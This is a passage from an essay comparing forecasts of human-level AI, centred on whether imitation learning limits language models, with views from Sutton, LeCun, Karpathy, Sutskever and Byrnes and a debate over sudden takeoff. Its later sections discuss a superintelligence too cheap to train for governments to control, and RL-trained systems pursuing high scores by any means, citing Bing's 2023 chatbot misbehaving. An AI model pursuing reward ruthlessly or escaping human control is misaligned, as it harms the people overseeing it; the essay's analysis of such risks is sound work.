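*StreamBench* (2024) measured whether models get better with practice. It gave them a long series of questions and told them whether each answer was right. The models improved when a program saved their correct answers and showed them as examples, but did worse when it included their wrong answers, marked as wrong. So these models learned from experience mainly by copying their own successes, whereas a person can often learn more from a mistake. Astra's revised programs for the maze game suggest that newer models can also use evidence that they were wrong, at least within one game.

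The essay on continual learning adds that an AI may be useful for a given purpose without this ability. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a model, but the model may still prove a theorem in that field first. A company can also retrain its models every few months on what the previous ones got wrong, so the series as a whole learns slowly in a way that no single model does.

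## What researchers forecast from the difference

Forecasters looking at the same language models disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, largely because they disagree about what kind of learning the models lack. Their dates are expert judgements, not calculations from a measured law of learning, and several of the forecasters run companies that depend on their predictions being right.

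Researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The combined answer gave an even chance by 2047. Other researchers in the survey answered a similar-sounding question, when machines could take over every occupation, and their combined answer gave an even chance by 2116. The survey predates the large role of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in training, so its medians are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

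### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton thinks intelligence comes from learning what one's own actions lead to. In September 2025 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that a language model learns to predict what a person would say next, while an animal learns to predict what will happen next. He argued that language models have no goal in the outside world, so nothing that happens after a model responds can teach it whether the response was good. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, but he gave Patel no date.

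Some people found this odd because they had read Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" as an argument for language models. Sutton argued there that general methods that use ever more computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. A post on the blog youngju.dev (2026) points out that he named two such general methods, learning and search. The post argues that language models have scaled up learning, but that they rely on a finite stock of human text and are still weak at creating new data by interacting with the world. On this view, they could be the largest attempt yet to build in human knowledge.

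Some parts of Sutton's premise are weaker than others. He told Patel that imitation plays only a small part in how children learn, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments on overimitation. Models trained with RLVR also learn from the results of their own attempts, and GPT-6 Astra revised its programs for the ARC-AGI-3 games when the games did not behave as it had predicted. But those revisions didn't change its weights, so Sutton can still say that the model learned nothing lasting.

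He and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on RL, had given a more detailed forecast in their April 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They wrote that high-quality human data were running out in mathematics, programming and science. They expected agents to learn from long streams of experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. They predicted that data from experience would eventually far exceed human data. Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated 100 million more through RL.

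Silver has since left to pursue a purer version of the idea. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, he raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for a company called Ineffable Intelligence. He is betting that superintelligence will emerge from systems that learn by experience and play, without imitating human data at all. The company has no product and probably won't have one for a long time.

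This goes further than the 2025 essay, since AlphaProof did start from human examples. It also faces the same problem as the Minecraft agent trained without imitation, which almost never did anything worth rewarding. Silver's approach needs either environments that reward a beginner early, as Go does, or a learner that explores far better than current ones. RLVR's growing share of training is some evidence for the essay, but little evidence about a learner that starts from nothing.

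### Learning how the world works

Yann LeCun thinks language models predict the wrong thing. In his view, an AI needs a world model to predict the effects of its actions, and it can't learn a good one from text. His design, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), predicts a compressed description of what comes next instead of every pixel or word. A separate part of the system would act and learn from the consequences.

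In January 2025 LeCun predicted that something better would replace the current kind of language model at the centre of AI systems in three to five years, between 2028 and 2030. He left Meta later that year and founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion. The site Transformer describes a robot that used one of Meta's JEPA models to move objects it had not seen before. The head of another world-model company told the site that world models are now at about the stage language models had reached with GPT-2 in 2019.

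In 2022 LeCun predicted that no model trained on text, however large, would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots soon answered such questions correctly. The broader evidence on whether models learn how the world works is mixed. Transformer cites a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, whose internal activity came to represent the board. It also cites a model that gave nearly flawless driving directions for New York, although its internal map contained impossible routes. Accurate predictions can evidently come from a good internal picture of the world or from a bad one that happens to work on the usual questions.

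### Pretraining and RL all the way

The leading AI companies expect to get much further with their current methods. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a country of geniuses in a data centre. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, interviewed Byrnes in early 2026 and summarized Amodei's forecast as about two years and probably less than five.

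OpenAI's date has not yet arrived, and Anthropic's original window has only just begun. Models have proved new theorems, which is the sort of work Anthropic had in mind, but this doesn't show that they can do comparable work in most disciplines.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gave the most detailed version of this view in its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI agents take over programming in early 2027 and then speed up AI research, which leads to superintelligence by the end of that year. If current models lack some important kind of learning, the automated researchers discover it. A limit on what models can learn by imitation would therefore cause little delay, as long as they could do AI research before reaching that limit.

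Kokotajlo's group offered *AI 2027* as one plausible course of events. At the end of 2025 it published a new model whose dates for automating programming were several years later, and it has kept updating its estimates. The steps that matter most for the forecast are still to come, but Shapira thought in early 2026 that events had followed the scenario fairly well until then, because agents that used to stumble had begun to finish long tasks.

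A reader of Byrnes's essay thought that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that language models, including those with reinforcement learning on top, will have been the main route. That leaves about a one-in-three chance of another route.

### Ghosts and students

Andrej Karpathy sided with neither Sutton nor the companies when he responded to Sutton's interview in October 2025. Evolution prepares an animal's brain before birth, and the animal then learns by living. Karpathy compared a language model to a ghost because it begins as an imitation of what people have left on the internet. He agrees with Sutton that animals and language models are very different, but he thinks imitation may be a practical substitute for the start that evolution gives an animal, since no company can rerun evolution.

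Karpathy told Patel that month that AGI was about a decade away. His reasons included the lack of continual learning and the crudeness of RL, which rewards or punishes every step of a solution based on the final result. In the same interview, he said coding agents had helped little with his latest project. By January 2026, he reported that agents were writing most of his code. His ten-year forecast may still be right, but within a few months agents had overcome at least one of the obstacles he described.

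Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, says that models generalize much worse than people. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he imagined two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first. He concludes that the period from 2020 to 2025, when researchers mainly made models bigger, is giving way to another age of research, now with far larger computers. He forecast that a system that learns as well as a person would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045.

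His premise fits the gap that Han and McClelland found between people and fine-tuned models, although that gap was only a factor of three or four. Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 fits his premise less well. Demis Hassabis is less committed either way. Transformer quotes him as saying that existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, and that there is roughly a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

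### A different kind of AI, in 5 to 25 years

Byrnes expects that language models will never reach superintelligence, even with more RLVR, images, tools and supporting software. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects it to come from brain-like AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he estimated that this new paradigm would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or 2030 to 2050, and said that nobody really knows.

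He bases the range mostly on history. The field went from the first large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and deep learning as a whole was a minor area of research in 2012. He therefore won't rule out 2030, but given where he thinks researchers stand, he doubts they could do it sooner. As for the late end of the range, money and effort don't guarantee a quick discovery. Mathematicians have been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis for far longer than 25 years.

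He used to say that language models would plateau, but he has since told Shapira that this was the wrong word, because chess programs also keep getting better at chess. He now says that in some directions language models will never be as powerful as a brain. He also admitted that their progress would have surprised him if he had been forced to guess earlier. His new position is more accurate but harder to refute, since steady progress on benchmarks no longer counts against it.

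To show what he thinks is missing, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. People developed language, science and a world economy over thousands of years without receiving data from anyone else, but he doesn't think the models would keep inventing knowledge and building on it. They would have to store each new field in their weights before they could build the next one, and some mechanism would have to choose which ideas to store, or errors would accumulate.

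A reader asked whether people who forgot everything after an hour could manage by taking careful notes. Byrnes answered by imagining a series of workers a century before linear algebra, who each have one hour to invent it and leave notes for the next. He thinks they would fail no matter how many there were, because a newcomer needs more than an hour to become familiar with the concepts in the notes. This is persuasive about people, but a model reads a textbook in seconds. Whether the argument applies to models again depends on whether they can think with concepts that they have only in context.

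### From no imitation to a sudden takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Byrnes expects a very short one, and his argument depends directly on the difference between imitation and other learning:

1. Imitation gives a language model much of human knowledge early in its development, so the model becomes useful long before it can go beyond that knowledge.
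2. Brain-like AGI gets no such gift. Like AlphaZero, it has to climb to human-level understanding by itself, and people will pay it little attention until it does something that language models can't.
3. Whatever could stop it from becoming superintelligent would already have stopped it from reaching that point, which requires language and real intellectual work.
4. So by the time anyone finds it impressive, developers have nearly finished.

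Byrnes guesses that the remaining work would take 0 to 30 person-years. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper limit for the length of this last stage. If no more work were needed, a single training run would pass both the start and the end of the stage, perhaps in the same week. By his reading, the same work takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, tens of thousands of times his upper estimate.

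The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the rate at which intelligence improves as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. The two forecasts can therefore both predict a fast takeoff for different reasons. In *AI 2027*, the difficulty is high and rising, but automated research raises the effort even faster. In Byrnes's account, the effort stays about the same and the difficulty is low. The AI he describes could go on to improve itself, but by then it would already be superintelligent or close to it.

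He also expects training to take little computation. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and he thinks the new kind of AI will need at most a thousandth of that, or 2 × 10^22. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each running at about 10^15 operations a second, would take 2 million seconds, or 23 days, at full speed. That roughly agrees with his guess of a couple of weeks. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could afford to train a superintelligence, and governments could not control it by watching the large data centres. He expects superintelligence to arrive in a world much like the present one, before its makers have deployed anything like it.

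The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is doubtful. It rests on the assumption that superintelligence and usefulness are obstacles of the same kind, so that clearing one nearly clears the other. But a method could do impressive things and still be so expensive that researchers might need years to make it cheap enough to scale further. Byrnes asks what slow bottleneck could hold the system at this stage and says he can't see one, but technologies often run into bottlenecks that people did not foresee.

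### Mixing imitation in

Ryan, the critic in the essay's comments, expects early versions of any new method to need perhaps a thousand times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime to match top experts. These versions would be better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and reaching the brain's efficiency would take a good deal more research. He therefore expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a large computing cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

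Ryan also uses the Go programs to estimate how much more computing power AI would need to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. AlphaZero gained about 2 to 4 standard deviations, measured by the spread of ability among human players, for each tenfold increase in computing power. Ryan puts a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5, and he estimates that closing this gap takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He expects AI in general to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top experts. At that rate, the same 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power, which even a rich company could not add in a few months.

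Imitation is his other reason to expect gradual progress. If, as he thinks, developers can mix it into nearly any method, an early brain-like system could borrow human knowledge and become useful while its own way of learning was still poor, which would give people advance warning. Step 2 of Byrnes's argument would then no longer hold, because the system would not have to improve unaided.

Byrnes answers that he expects imitation to hinder a brain-like learner, a point he illustrates with the imagined module in Alice's brain. He adds that even if the mixing worked, it wouldn't matter if the mixture did no better than a language model, because his claim covers only the progress from AI that does impressive things language models can't do to superintelligence.

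The second part of Byrnes's argument is consistent, but it works only if no mixture of imitation learning and RL falls in between. In the Minecraft experiments, imitation followed by RL achieved what neither had achieved alone, which suggests that some mixtures might. Nobody has built a brain-like learner to try this on, so Byrnes could still be right about that case. But most of the burden of proof is on him, because developers have an obvious incentive to try every combination.

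Byrnes's own comparison of language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo also raises a problem for him. Ryan points out that those programs played quite well. If the analogy holds, language models will first automate a substantial part of human work, and the new paradigm will then take a year or two and vast computing resources to surpass the best people. This is very different from a small group surprising the world from a basement. Byrnes calls the analogy imperfect. He told Shapira that he doubts AI will replace 80% of salaried jobs within a few years, and that he expects catastrophe or utopia to come before mass unemployment.

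Other commenters argued that evolution improves brains through small changes, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts that help separately. Engineers copying it should then see gradual gains. Someone else replied that this depends on the order in which they copy the parts. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that worked, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes thinks the decisive part is the cortex, and that AI researchers already know about most of the others. A sudden jump therefore remains possible, but this exchange doesn't show that one is likely.

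### How long a new paradigm would take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander disputes the common inference that AGI is far away if language models fall short. He asks how large a step AGI needs and how long ago the last step of that size happened. Researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind language models, nine years ago, and he dates modern deep learning to sixteen years ago.

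Alexander then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will last about that long again. In its usual form, a paradigm that has lasted t years has a t/(t + x) probability of surviving x more. The median remaining life is therefore t years, which is 9 for the transformer and 16 for deep learning. The probability of replacement reaches 25% after t/3 years, which is 3 years for the transformer and a little over 5 for deep learning. Alexander notes that these are about the same dates that believers in language models give for AGI.

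The same formula gives a 25% chance that the transformer will last more than 27 years and deep learning more than 48. Alexander regards the rule as an upper bound because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI will soon help them, so he leaves out these longer estimates. He may be right, but a single waiting time is weak evidence for a forecast. The rule is still good enough to support his main point, that the need for a new paradigm is no reason to relax.

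He also thinks the new paradigm would scale up faster than the old one, because the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT went mostly into building larger models, and companies now have the computers for that. Finally, he argues that new paradigms have tended to take over when older ones stopped improving with scale. He therefore expects the next one to begin where language models stop and to continue at the same rate, so extrapolating from current models may work even if their method fails.

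Byrnes agrees with the conclusion about urgency but rejects this last step. He expects his new paradigm to start far behind language models and then quickly overtake them, so extrapolating from current models would not predict when it will arrive. One commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* took a position between the two, based on the price of computing. The commenter estimated that a human lifetime of brain activity corresponds to about 3 × 10^23 operations, which cost roughly $200,000 to run in 2025 and should cost $30,000 by 2030. Many more groups will then be able to run experiments at the scale of a brain. On these grounds alone, the commenter put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than about 25%, but thought language models raised it because a new paradigm could build on them.

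### What imitation and reward do to conduct

Byrnes uses the same difference to forecast how AI systems will behave. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, he argues that models that gain abilities by imitation also pick up human-like conduct, while RL strengthens the pursuit of a high score by any available means. His example is Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which he says had no RL in its training and misbehaved in a recognizably human way. He expects more RLVR to dilute the decency that models take from human text, and he expects brain-like AGI to have none by default. People are the best evidence against such a general rule, because by his own account they get their abilities from reward, yet most of them are not ruthless. What a system is rewarded for must therefore matter a great deal. Byrnes accepts this, and he studies how the brain's reward function gives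 people their social instincts so that developers could put something similar into an AI. He thinks nobody yet knows how to do this, and his forecast of ruthlessness is conditional on the problem remaining unsolved.

### Where the forecasts part

Nearly all of these forecasters expect steady improvement on benchmarks, so seeing it would do little to show who is right. The table lists observations on which their forecasts differ.

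| Observation | Who expects it | Who would be surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Language models invent a new field and build on it for months without new human data | Amodei, Kokotajlo | Byrnes |
| A system that never imitated people learns to do useful intellectual work | Silver, Sutton | Han and colleagues, if it learned from natural language without first practising on simpler tasks |
| Language models replace most salaried workers, and society carries on | Shapira | Byrnes |
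| The first impressive AI of a new kind needs a huge data centre and works best combined with a language model | Ryan | Byrnes |
| By 2030 most developers have stopped building AI systems around language models | LeCun | OpenAI, Anthropic |

Researchers could test a small version of the first row now. Byrnes told Shapira that if he spent a year inventing an unusual programming language and kept it off the internet, he guessed he would use it better than a coding agent could. Someone could invent such a language, give an agent the manual and a few months of work in it, and compare the agent with the inventor on new programs. Repeated training on the agent's own work would need to be a separate condition, because Byrnes's claim about context doesn't cover it.

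The result would be informative only if each side committed beforehand to the size of the project and the help the agent may have. Byrnes admits that he finds it hard to derive concrete predictions about future models from the limit he believes in. His opponents have a similar problem, since they can answer almost any failure by asking for a larger model or better software.

The decisive observation in the row about a new kind of AI could also come too late to guide anyone's preparations. If Byrnes is right, it could come within weeks of superintelligence, whereas Ryan expects people to have a year or more to watch an expensive, uneven system improve.
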